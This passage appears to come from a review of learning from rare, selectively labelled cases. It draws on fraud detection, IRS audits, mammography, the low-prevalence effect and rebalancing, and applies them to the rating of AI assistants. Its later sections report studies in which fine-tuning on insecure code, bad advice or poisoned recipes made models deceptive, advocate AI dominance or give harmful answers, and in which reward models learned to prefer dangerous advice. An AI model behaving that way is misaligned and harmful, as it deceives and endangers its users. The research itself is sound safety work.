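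They had more success with payments that nobody had checked. Each day they added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training set and labelled them all genuine, which would be wrong for only about two of them. Precision rose by 5.84%, probably because the checked alerts included so few ordinary payments. This helps the model recognize genuine payments but cannot reveal a new kind of fraud.

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses random checks on a much larger scale. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train one of its models for selecting targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used nine years of these audits to simulate different policies with 600 audits a year.

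| Policy | Tax recovered | Error in estimated average underpayment | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Audit the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Same, but with 10% random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Choosing 10% of audits at random removed more than half of the error, and any loss of revenue was within the margin of uncertainty. But auditing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most tax, so blind spots did not visibly reduce revenue. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the predictions and yearly changes in the returns led this policy to explore by accident, but they warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. Every policy also started with two years of random audits, which would have helped it avoid the trap in the subscription example.

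Payment companies have the reverse problem when they block a payment, because they never learn whether it was fraudulent. Manapat describes in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* how this affected the payment company Stripe. A model trained after a year of blocking did much worse than the previous one, because the blocked frauds were missing from its training data. Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and count each one 20 times.

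The same sample gives an estimate of recall. In Manapat's example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds have low scores and go through normally, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

To get this information, Stripe knowingly accepts some fraud. To reduce the cost, it let through fewer of the payments its model scored as most likely to be fraudulent, but this made the estimates unstable. If a company lets through only one in 10,000 payments at some score, each one counts 10,000 times in the estimate, so a single payment can change it sharply.

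Random checks can also reduce the total work when companies use them to decide which payments need no human review. Deng (2026) simulated this on public datasets in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*. In a set of online payments, checking 5% of cases at random left 27.0% needing human review, including the random checks. Checking 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because the extra evidence justified approving more payments automatically. Checking 30% raised it to 37.6%. Delayed labels weakened the evidence, and in a set of Bitcoin transactions, the share the system could handle automatically fell from 75% with immediate labels to 42% when labels arrived seven periods late. Deng also proves that old labels can't guarantee anything about current risk unless the company assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes.

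### Undersampling and SMOTE

Fraud researchers often rebalance their training data. Undersampling does this by discarding genuine payments. SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling, creates artificial frauds by picking points on the line between a real fraud and one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained each of their 100 trees on every fraud and a different random selection of genuine payments. Each tree had balanced training data, while the forest as a whole used many more genuine payments than any one tree. Their experiments don't isolate how much this helped. Carcillo and colleagues found some evidence that limiting the genuine examples can improve ranking. Precision peaked when they added about 2% of each day's payments as genuine examples, and fell when they added many more. In the same experiments, SMOTE and simple copying improved the ROC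 area over the baseline but not the precision of the top 100 alerts.

In other studies, rebalancing did not help ranking. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes work by Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) on logistic regression, in which undersampling, copying and SMOTE all failed to improve the ROC area. Models trained with these methods caught more of the rare cases, but moving the threshold achieved the same balance between missed cases and false alarms. Yang and colleagues (2024), also cited in the review, built 1,566 models from health records and found that copying and undersampling generally did not improve ranking either.

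The damage to calibration is much more consistent. Goorbergh and colleagues found that all three methods strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class, and Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports poorer calibration in ensembles of decision trees, the kind of model used in both fraud studies. In Carcillo and colleagues' system, 0.13% of cards were fraudulent overall. Among cards with a score near 0.5, the share was 0.35%, so reading that score as an even chance of fraud would overstate the probability by a factor of more than 100. The share was 23% for scores above 0.95 and 62% for scores above 0.99.

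The correction for enrichment described earlier removes the part of this error that comes from changing the base rate, but it may not be enough for SMOTE. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which repeated published clinical prediction tasks with and without rebalancing, warns that SMOTE can create impossible combinations of values, and that recalibration may not undo what a model learns from them. Researchers would often miss such problems, since none of the 71 empirical studies in the SMOTE review reported calibration.

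### Measuring the alerts that people will read

In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' comparison, the alerts-only model had the worst area under the ROC curve but nearly the best precision. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it counts every genuine payment equally. A model can therefore increase this area by correctly ordering the payments ranked 50,000th and 60,000th, although no investigator will look at either.

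On a day with 185,000 payments and 440 frauds, two models might each catch 80 frauds, but one raises 20 false alarms and the other 100. Their false positive rates, 0.01% and 0.05%, would be indistinguishable on a ROC curve, and their accuracy is also nearly the same, above 99.7% for both. But their precision is 80% and 44%, a gap that shows clearly on a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold.

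Low error rates in live systems can mislead in the same way. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, fraud makes up about one payment in 1,000, and the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

Precision has drawbacks too. It depends on the base rate, and it can't reach 100% when there are fewer frauds than checks. If 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators find 40 of them in 100 checks, precision is 40%, but the maximum possible was 50%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend dividing precision by that maximum when comparing systems on past data.

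### Where the comparison with assistants breaks down

Assistant feedback has the same selection problem as card fraud. If a developer sends expert raters only the responses that a classifier flags, the next classifier will have the same gaps as the first. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation and financial auditing among the fields with selective labels. The fraud results also suggest keeping expert-checked flags separate from the far more numerous unflagged responses, or at least giving the checked flags more influence, though none of these studies tested that on an assistant.

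Blocked responses are easier to study than blocked payments. An expert can judge the text of a blocked response without anyone sending it to the user, but Stripe could learn the outcome of a blocked payment only by letting it through.

Fraud detection differs from detecting harmful responses mainly in its labels. A cardholder usually knows whether they made a payment, so a phone call can establish whether it was fraud. Whether a response to someone in crisis was harmful is often a matter of judgment, and even the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI often disagreed. The judgment can also depend on what the user said in an earlier chat. Precision among the top alerts therefore depends partly on who reviews them and what the reviewers can see.

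Customer reports also reveal missed fraud much more reliably than user feedback reveals harmful assistant responses. Cardholders have a reason to report missing money, so even fraud that the model missed often gets a correct label within weeks. A user who follows bad medical advice may never connect the result with the chat, and Anthropic's study found that users sometimes give potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up. Waiting longer for complaints would not correct those labels, so experts would have to find the cases by reading a random sample.

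## What medical screening found about looking for rare cases

Experts who read a random sample of an assistant's responses would see few harmful ones, much like radiologists who read screening mammograms, about 3 in 1,000 of which show cancer. In studies of such work, people often find a smaller share of the cases when cases are rare. The opening example assumed that the detector's recall stayed at 90% at both base rates, which is reasonable for a classifier with a fixed threshold but less so for people.

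### The low-prevalence effect

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images in an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a 2007 experiment in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage, misses also rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) recount in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

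The main explanation is that people shift their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they say yes, which works like a classifier's threshold. Signal detection theory separates the criterion from sensitivity, a person's ability to tell targets from everything else. The table assumes a rater who starts with the opening detector's error rates and changes only the criterion. It also assumes 100 harmful responses among 100,000, and bell-shaped distributions of evidence with equal spread for harmful and harmless responses.

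| Criterion | Harms found | Harms missed | False flags | Total errors | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser | 95 | 5 | 2,480 | 2,485 | 3.7% |
| Original | 90 | 10 | 999 | 1,009 | 8.3% |
| Stricter | 70 | 30 | 102 | 132 | 41% |

The stricter criterion triples the missed harms but cuts total errors by 87%. At the original criterion, a rater told about every error would hear of 999 false flags and 10 misses, and would have good reason to become stricter. Becoming stricter makes sense if the goal is to make as few errors as possible, but not if a missed harm is much worse than a false flag.

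*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

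A rare kind of target can be hard to find even when targets overall are more common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Raters of an assistant's responses might likewise catch most harmful responses but miss many of a rare kind, such as those that suggest dangerous drug combinations.

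### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested 14 radiologists during their normal work at a large hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the screening queue under fictitious names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Only one radiologist read each mammogram. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

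The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly called back 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible to experts.

The settings differed in consequences as well as prevalence. Calling a case suspicious in the laboratory did not affect a patient, which may have made the readers more willing to do it. Evans and colleagues could not easily avoid this problem, because radiologists would notice if half the patients in a screening clinic had cancer, and a realistic base rate in the laboratory would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

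A stricter criterion may not explain the whole difference either. Under the table's assumptions, a shift that cut false positives from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to only about 17%. Chance could account for part of the gap, since there were only 50 cases of each kind. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier work by Wolfe and Van Wert suggesting that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

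Whatever the mix of causes, tests on enriched data could overestimate raters' recall. A developer who tested these radiologists on the half-positive set would measure 88% recall, but their recall at work was 70%.

### Attempts to counter the effect

Some misses seem to be slips by people who are used to answering no. Fleck and Mitroff greatly reduced misses by letting people correct their last answer (*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, 2007). But Lyu and colleagues write that slips have not held up as a general explanation, and in their own experiments people sometimes rejected even very clear targets.

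Other researchers have tried to loosen the criterion. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. People kept the looser criterion in the long blocks. Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that they had missed targets, and people then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the misses in summaries after each block of mammograms, and people became too willing to report cancer. Lyu and colleagues doubt that false feedback would work for long, because people stop responding to information they know is unreliable. Rewards can also weaken the effect, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023).

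Supervisors could instead add cases with known answers to the normal queue. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that this did no better than having two people screen each case. Evans and colleagues still recommend inserted cases for auditing readers. For raters of AI outputs, such cases would give an estimate of recall on the kinds of harm inserted, even if they did not improve recall.

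### How categories widen when examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for one group, eventually reducing them from 50% to 6%. That group began to call dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The group whose mix stayed constant did not change. In follow-up studies, the shift persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent.

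The task in the last of the seven studies is the most similar to rating an assistant's responses. Participants played the role of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Replications have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reproduced the shift with colours in two experiments. But on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, which is for organising replications, Lukas Roeseler reports that a student failed to replicate the first study with online participants. Clearer Thinking, which repeats psychology experiments, tried to replicate a related 2022 study by Devine and colleagues, in which young women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. The replication, with 201 women, found no significant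 effect, but they saw very few bodies in the ambiguous range, so the test was weak. The effect may also vary between people. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that older adults appear not to show it.

Lyu and colleagues, whose team included Levari and Wolfe, showed that feedback can determine the direction of the shift. They reduced blue dots from 50% to 10% and had the same people do the task with and without feedback after each dot. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are calling dots blue less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback see that most of their errors are false alarms.

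The looser shift is less reliable than the stricter one. In a second experiment with shapes, it disappeared among people who had already done the task with feedback. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people who searched for a letter without feedback raised more false alarms when targets were rare, but their miss rate did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the stricter shift but did not reliably produce the looser one.

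### Which effect would dominate among raters of AI outputs

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, looked for both effects among 803 users of an app for labelling medical images. Users competed for cash prizes by judging skin lesions in blocks of 80, of which 20% or 50% were cancerous. With feedback, they were less willing to call a lesion cancerous when cancer was rarer. Without feedback, they were slightly more willing, but the difference could be due to chance. Blocks with feedback, but not those without it, also affected how readily users called lesions cancerous in the next block. A longer delay between blocks did not significantly weaken this effect. Medical expertise made no difference to the shifts.

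Raters of an assistant's responses often work without an answer key, which would favour a wider definition of harm or no shift at all. Partial feedback could instead narrow their definition. If supervisors review only flagged responses, raters will hear about their false flags but never about the harms they missed. Wolfe points to a similar imbalance in airport security, where screeners open a suspect bag immediately but probably get no feedback when they miss a weapon. Knowing the base rate may be enough to make people flag fewer cases, since the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic even though they got no immediate feedback on each case.

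The type of harm probably matters too. A rater looking for one wrong dose has to search a long answer and may stop too soon. Deciding whether a joke is cruel enough to count as harmful depends more on the rater's threshold, which may shift. The same rater could therefore miss more medical errors and flag more mild jokes, which would reduce both recall and precision.

A few severe examples might keep people from widening their definition of a rare category. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study in which Levari reduced or eliminated this widening by adding more extreme examples of the rare category. The result supports the theory that people judge each case relative to the range and frequency of the cases they have seen.

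Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a category that became rare. When they tested it on data with few examples of that category, it found only 61% of them, although 99% of the cases it put in the category belonged there. The network had correct labels during training, so it was more like the people who received feedback. A language model that judges each response separately, with its weights fixed, is not affected by how common harm was in earlier responses. Its criterion might depend on the examples it was trained on, but it would not drift during a day's work as a person's might.

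### Verification bias

Radiologists' recall is hard to measure because doctors do not biopsy everyone with a clear mammogram. If only people who test positive get the definitive test, the estimate of recall will be too high, an error called verification bias.

Suppose 100,000 women have a screening test and 500 of them have cancer. The test has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. Doctors biopsy every woman who tests positive and a random 10% of the others.

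| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive test, all with biopsies | 350 | 9,950 |
| Negative test, with biopsies | 15 | 8,955 |
| Negative test, no biopsy | 135 | 80,595 |

Among the women with biopsies, the test appears to have found 350 of 365 cancers, a recall of 96%. Without the random biopsies, recall would appear to be 100%. The false positive rate of 53% is also far too high, because it leaves out most healthy women, who had no biopsy. Precision is still correct at 3.4%, since every woman with a positive test had a biopsy.

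The researcher can correct the estimate by counting each biopsied woman with a negative test ten times, a correction like the one Stripe made for the payments it let through. That gives 150 missed cancers and the true recall of 70%. If doctors had chosen women with symptoms instead of a random sample, the group would contain too many cancers and the corrected recall would be too low. The same bias arises if experts review only the responses that a safety classifier flags.

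Screening programmes have another way to find misses, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, reports that doctors diagnose about 15–40% of the cancers in a screened population between screening rounds. When experts look back at earlier mammograms, they find that 30–50% of cancers were already visible. Evans and colleagues note that such estimates depend on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. Similarly, experts who know that a user came to harm may overestimate how obvious the faults in the assistant's response were.

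### Rebalancing clinical risk models

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022), discussed earlier in the fraud section, used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of them malignant. The records covered only women who had surgery, because the diagnosis required tissue. A model trained on them may therefore estimate risk incorrectly for the wider group of women whose doctors are still deciding whether to operate.

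The researchers trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, copying or SMOTE. All the models had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79–0.80. At the usual threshold of 50%, the models trained on the original data found about 30% of the malignant tumours. Recall rose to 69–75%, with a false positive rate of 22–26%, when the researchers either rebalanced the data or kept the original data and lowered the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set.

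Rebalancing made the predicted odds of cancer about four times too high. The change in base rate explains most of this, since the training set had 2,177 benign and 518 malignant tumours, a ratio of about 4.2. Adjusting the constant term, as King and Zeng recommend, removed the average error in simulations. SMOTE also made the predictions too extreme, as did copying to a lesser extent, and changing the constant cannot fix that.

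The errors could affect treatment if left uncorrected. If doctors refer women to a specialist when the predicted risk reaches 30%, they implicitly accept up to 2.3 unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. By that standard, using the rebalanced models was worse than referring nobody.

In simulations with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, undersampling often reduced the ROC area, especially when events were rare. With 2,500 patients and a base rate of 1%, undersampling leaves only about 50 patients to train on.

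Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested only logistic regression and called for studies of other methods. Later results are more varied. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) describes work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling seemed to improve ranking for some machine learning methods, although the models often overestimated risk. It also cites a method by Yang and colleagues that improved detection of rare deaths after surgery by combining several kinds of resampling while keeping the examples diverse.

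## Experiments that vary the share of harmful examples

Because a language model writes text as well as predicting outcomes, training can present harmful examples either as cases to recognize or avoid, or as answers to reproduce. Researchers have mostly studied these two roles in separate experiments, and a 1% share of harmful examples means something different in each.

### Recognizing harm without labels

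Developers often do not know which of their examples are harmful. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get a language model to recognize harm without correct labels for the task. They used sequences of ten computer commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini. The safe sequences were attempts to complete an ordinary task, while the malicious ones downloaded and ran a dummy malware file under the pretense of completing one.

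The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Each method then used one of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, to rank new sequences by how suspicious they looked. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | ROC area when training data were 99% or 100% safe |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompting | Asks the model whether a sequence is suspicious, sometimes showing examples the model labelled itself | 0.75 at most |
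| Unlabelled probes | Look for a pattern in the model's internal activations that divides the training set | 0.75 at most |
| Ensembles | Combine the scores of many probes | 0.75 at most |
| Probe from an easy task | Learns true from false on labelled statements about which number is larger | 0.67 (8B), 0.87 (70B) |

The probe from the easy task was not trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it. It worked well only on the larger model. On the smaller model, an unlabelled probe reached 0.75 when trained on a balanced set.

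The way one unlabelled probe works suggests why imbalance could hurt. The probe compares the model's activations on two versions of each sequence, one with the prompt ending in "Yes" (it is suspicious) and one in "No". It then finds the direction in which the difference between the two varies most across the training set. If a share *p* of the sequences is malicious, a simple harmful-or-harmless feature has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 in a balanced set but 0.0099, about 25 times less, when 1% are malicious. The probe may then pick out some other distinction, such as the type of task.

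A second experiment, on solutions to school maths problems, fits this account less well. The unlabelled probes did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when half were. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, even though correctness did not vary there either. This surprised Canavan and colleagues. Data from a deployed assistant are mostly good responses, so they resemble the all-correct set, on which the probes did badly.

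The results may overstate how well the unlabelled probes work, because the researchers chose whether a high score meant "safe" or "malicious" by checking which gave the better result. Authorship may also have given away the labels in the command data, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. The experiment did not involve fine-tuning, so it measured whether a model's existing knowledge of harm is easy to extract, not whether training would teach the model to avoid harm.

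In practice, a developer without labels would have no test set to reveal the failure. Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier and using those guesses to rebalance the data, but the classifier could also rely on the wrong feature.

### When one group of users supplies most of the comparisons

Feedback can also be imbalanced because some users give far more of it than others. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulated users who wanted different things from a robot but agreed about safety. In one task, the majority wanted the robot to stand still and others wanted it to run, but everyone wanted it to stay out of certain areas. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. A reward model trained on all the comparisons still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it scored the behaviour the majority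 liked too highly.

The imbalance in Lin and Brown's data was between users' goals, and harmful behaviour was not the rare class. Some of the data came from robots trained without regard for safety, so comparisons between safe and unsafe behaviour were probably common.

Safe behaviour provably always ranks higher if every user considers a safety violation worse than anything they could gain on their own goal. This is because every user's comparisons then favour safe behaviour, regardless of who supplies most of them. The proof assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the number of comparisons that involve safety would matter.

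When users disagree about goals, a large enough majority can determine the reward model's whole ranking of behaviours on those goals. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, and any two disputed ones have at least 25 others between them in the majority's ranking. Lin and Brown's formula then guarantees that the reward model's ranking will match the majority's if the majority supplies more than 79% of the comparisons. If disputed behaviours can be next to each other in the ranking, the formula guarantees this only above 99%.

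Their remedy was to infer groups of users from the comparisons, learn a separate set of skills for each, and let the robot combine those skills on new tasks. With this method, the robot's performance changed by less than 0.02 on a normalized scale when the data became imbalanced. It fell by at least 0.1 when they instead added the pooled reward model's scores to the new task's reward. They also ran a toy language test in which 80% of the data came from one user and 20% from another. A model that pursued only the new task had a safety cost of 0.24. The remedy reduced that to zero but lowered the task score from 0.95 to 0.75.

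### Dropping desirable or undesirable examples

KTO, the method that trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, gives each class its own weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping this ratio between 1 and 1.5:

(desirable weight × number of desirable examples) / (undesirable weight × number of undesirable examples)

In the run that dropped 90% of the desirable examples and still beat DPO, each remaining desirable example had a weight of 13.3 and each undesirable one a weight of 1. There was one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, so the desirable examples had 1.33 times the total weight of the undesirable ones.

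Rare harm is the reverse of this situation. With 100 harmful responses and 99,900 harmless ones, the same rule would give each harmful response between 666 and 999 times the weight of a harmless one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that tasks such as preventing toxicity may need even more weight on the undesirable class, because their rule came from benchmarks that mostly reward good answers. Their experiment with dropped examples measured general quality, so it doesn't show whether these weights or heavier ones would work for rare harm.

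KTO can also come to give very little weight to a rare example. The size of an example's gradient is proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* depends on how much likelier the response has become since training began. At the start, *s* is 0.5 for every example, so the product is 0.25. Suppose training on other data then makes each token of a 300-token harmful response 18% likelier. With a typical setting of the method, and little drift in other responses, the product falls to about 0.007. The flag against the harmful response then has about 1/36 of its initial effect, even though the model has become more likely to produce that response.

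Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an example that is very hard for the model to learn may have the wrong label. They acknowledge that the method could also ignore hard examples that matter, and suggest training for longer with a setting that weakens the effect.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of desirable and undesirable examples separately. They adapted KTO to a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The full dataset had about 13,500 examples, and they weighted the two classes to always count equally. Removing examples of either class lowered the model's win rate against its original version, but removing desirable examples lowered it much more.

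The undesirable responses in this dataset were not very bad. A language model judging the test set gave them a win rate of 47% against the original model's own responses, compared with 70% for the desirable ones. Removing examples of slightly worse answers does little harm to general quality. A shortage of undesirable examples could still matter for safety, which Jindal and colleagues did not measure, because an undesirable example may be the only one that shows a particular danger.

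### Harmful examples as answers to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every example, so a harmful example left in by mistake directly teaches harmful behavior. That behavior can also extend well beyond the subject of the example, an effect called emergent misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then responded to unrelated prompts by advocating AI dominance, giving unsafe advice and acting deceptively.

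*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in several fields, whether the errors were obvious or subtle. Good advice in the same fields did not cause it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that harmless versions of the datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, which rules out fine-tuning alone as the cause.

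One explanation is that the model adopts the character of someone who would give such answers. A pretrained model can already imitate many kinds of people, so fine-tuning would only have to make one kind more likely. A related explanation comes from work by Soligo and colleagues, described in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). They found that a model can learn to misbehave in one subject only, but that misbehaving in general achieves a lower loss for the same size of change to the weights, so gradient descent tends to find the general solution.

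In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by earlier training on insecure code. Unlike bad advice generated for the experiment, data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the evidence comes from generated data, in which the errors are probably more uniform than in an assistant's ordinary output.

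### Mixtures from 1% to 50% harmful

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that the spread of misalignment depends on the share of incorrect data. In *PRISM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results for shares as low as 1%. They fine-tuned models on correct answers mixed with wrong maths, wrong medical answers or insecure code, then measured how often the models answered dishonestly on MASK, an honesty test that does not cover the subjects of the training data.

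| Model and harmful data | Before fine-tuning | 1% harmful | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, wrong maths | 53.3% | 48.5% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wrong medical answers | 53.3% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B, wrong maths | 52.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B, insecure code | 59.9% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B, wrong maths | 59.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
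| Average | 55.8% | 50.6% | 55.5% | 58.8% | 63.9% |

Dishonesty rose with the harmful share in all five settings. Each extra percentage point of harmful data seems to have had the most effect within the first few percent. Between 1% and 10%, average dishonesty rose by about half a point per percentage point, compared with less than 0.2 points between 20% and 50%.

With 1% harmful data, however, every model was less dishonest than before fine-tuning. The correct answers that made up the other 99% may have improved honesty by more than the harmful ones reduced it. A model trained only on correct answers would therefore be a better baseline than the original model for measuring the effect of the harmful 1%.

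The individual figures are noisy because each comes from a single run. When Lin and colleagues removed random examples from the mixtures and trained again, some of the rates moved by about five points in either direction, even though random removal should hardly change the harmful share. The table may also overstate the typical effect, because the study covered only combinations of model and data in which harmful training had clearly made the model worse.

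Their main aim was to find and remove the harmful examples before training. Asking another language model whether each example was harmful did not help. Average dishonesty across the 20 mixtures was 57.2% without filtering, 56.9% after removing random examples and 57.0% after removing those the language model flagged. Their own method estimates how much each example pushes the model towards dishonest answers. Removing the examples it ranked highest lowered the average to 53.1%, but it separated harmful examples from correct ones only moderately well, with an average ROC area of 0.66.

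### Harm that appears only in some contexts

An average over general questions can miss what a model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which all fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at any of these shares, but they did give them to questions related to fish or the sea, and more often when the share of poisonous recipes was higher. A developer who ran only the general test would have concluded that mixing in 90% safe recipes had solved the problem. The safe recipes may have helped confine the misaligned answers to questions about fish or the sea, by showing the models where the harmful behavior did not apply.

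*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes tests of several other defences, including penalising drift from the starting model and adding automatically selected safe data. None fully prevented the spread while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on.

### A thousand harmful pairs and a reward model

Puri and Prakash looked for emergent misalignment in reward models. Each training set had 1,000 pairs of responses about either medicine or personal finance, and the label favoured the harmful response in every pair. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The harmful response says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department, while the sound one says a doctor should see the child that day.

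They trained a Llama-based reward model for one pass over the 1,000 pairs, then tested it on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. As a control, they trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labelled as preferred. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Test | Original | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
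|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject of the training pairs | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| The seven other kinds of advice | 0% | 8% | 86% | 97% |
| Open-ended questions on other topics | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

The inversion spread to advice on law, careers and home safety, among other topics, but much less to open-ended questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test, accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 90%. The reward models had therefore learned to favour plausible bad advice in particular, and still recognized most other kinds of harm. Their overall RewardBench 2 scores fell by only about five points, so a developer who checked the overall score might not have noticed a problem.

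Most of the change came from narrow training itself. A reward model's score depends on the angle between its final activation and a fixed direction, and smaller angles give higher scores. Originally, the average angle was about 15 degrees smaller for sound responses than for harmful ones. The politeness control shrank that gap to 1.2 degrees. Harmful training reversed it, so that the average angle was about one degree smaller for harmful responses. Fine-tuning on a narrow but harmless preference might therefore make a reward model easier to corrupt later, although Puri and Prakash did not test this.

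They also trained ordinary language models on the same pairs. Llama gave the harmful response a higher probability in 25% of pairs before training, about 55% after supervised fine-tuning on the harmful responses, and about 70% after DPO. These shares are not directly comparable with a reward model's scores, because they depend on how likely each wording is. When the models wrote their own answers to open-ended questions, 1.2–8% of answers were misaligned after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, none of 800 answers were misaligned, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% by the rule of three.

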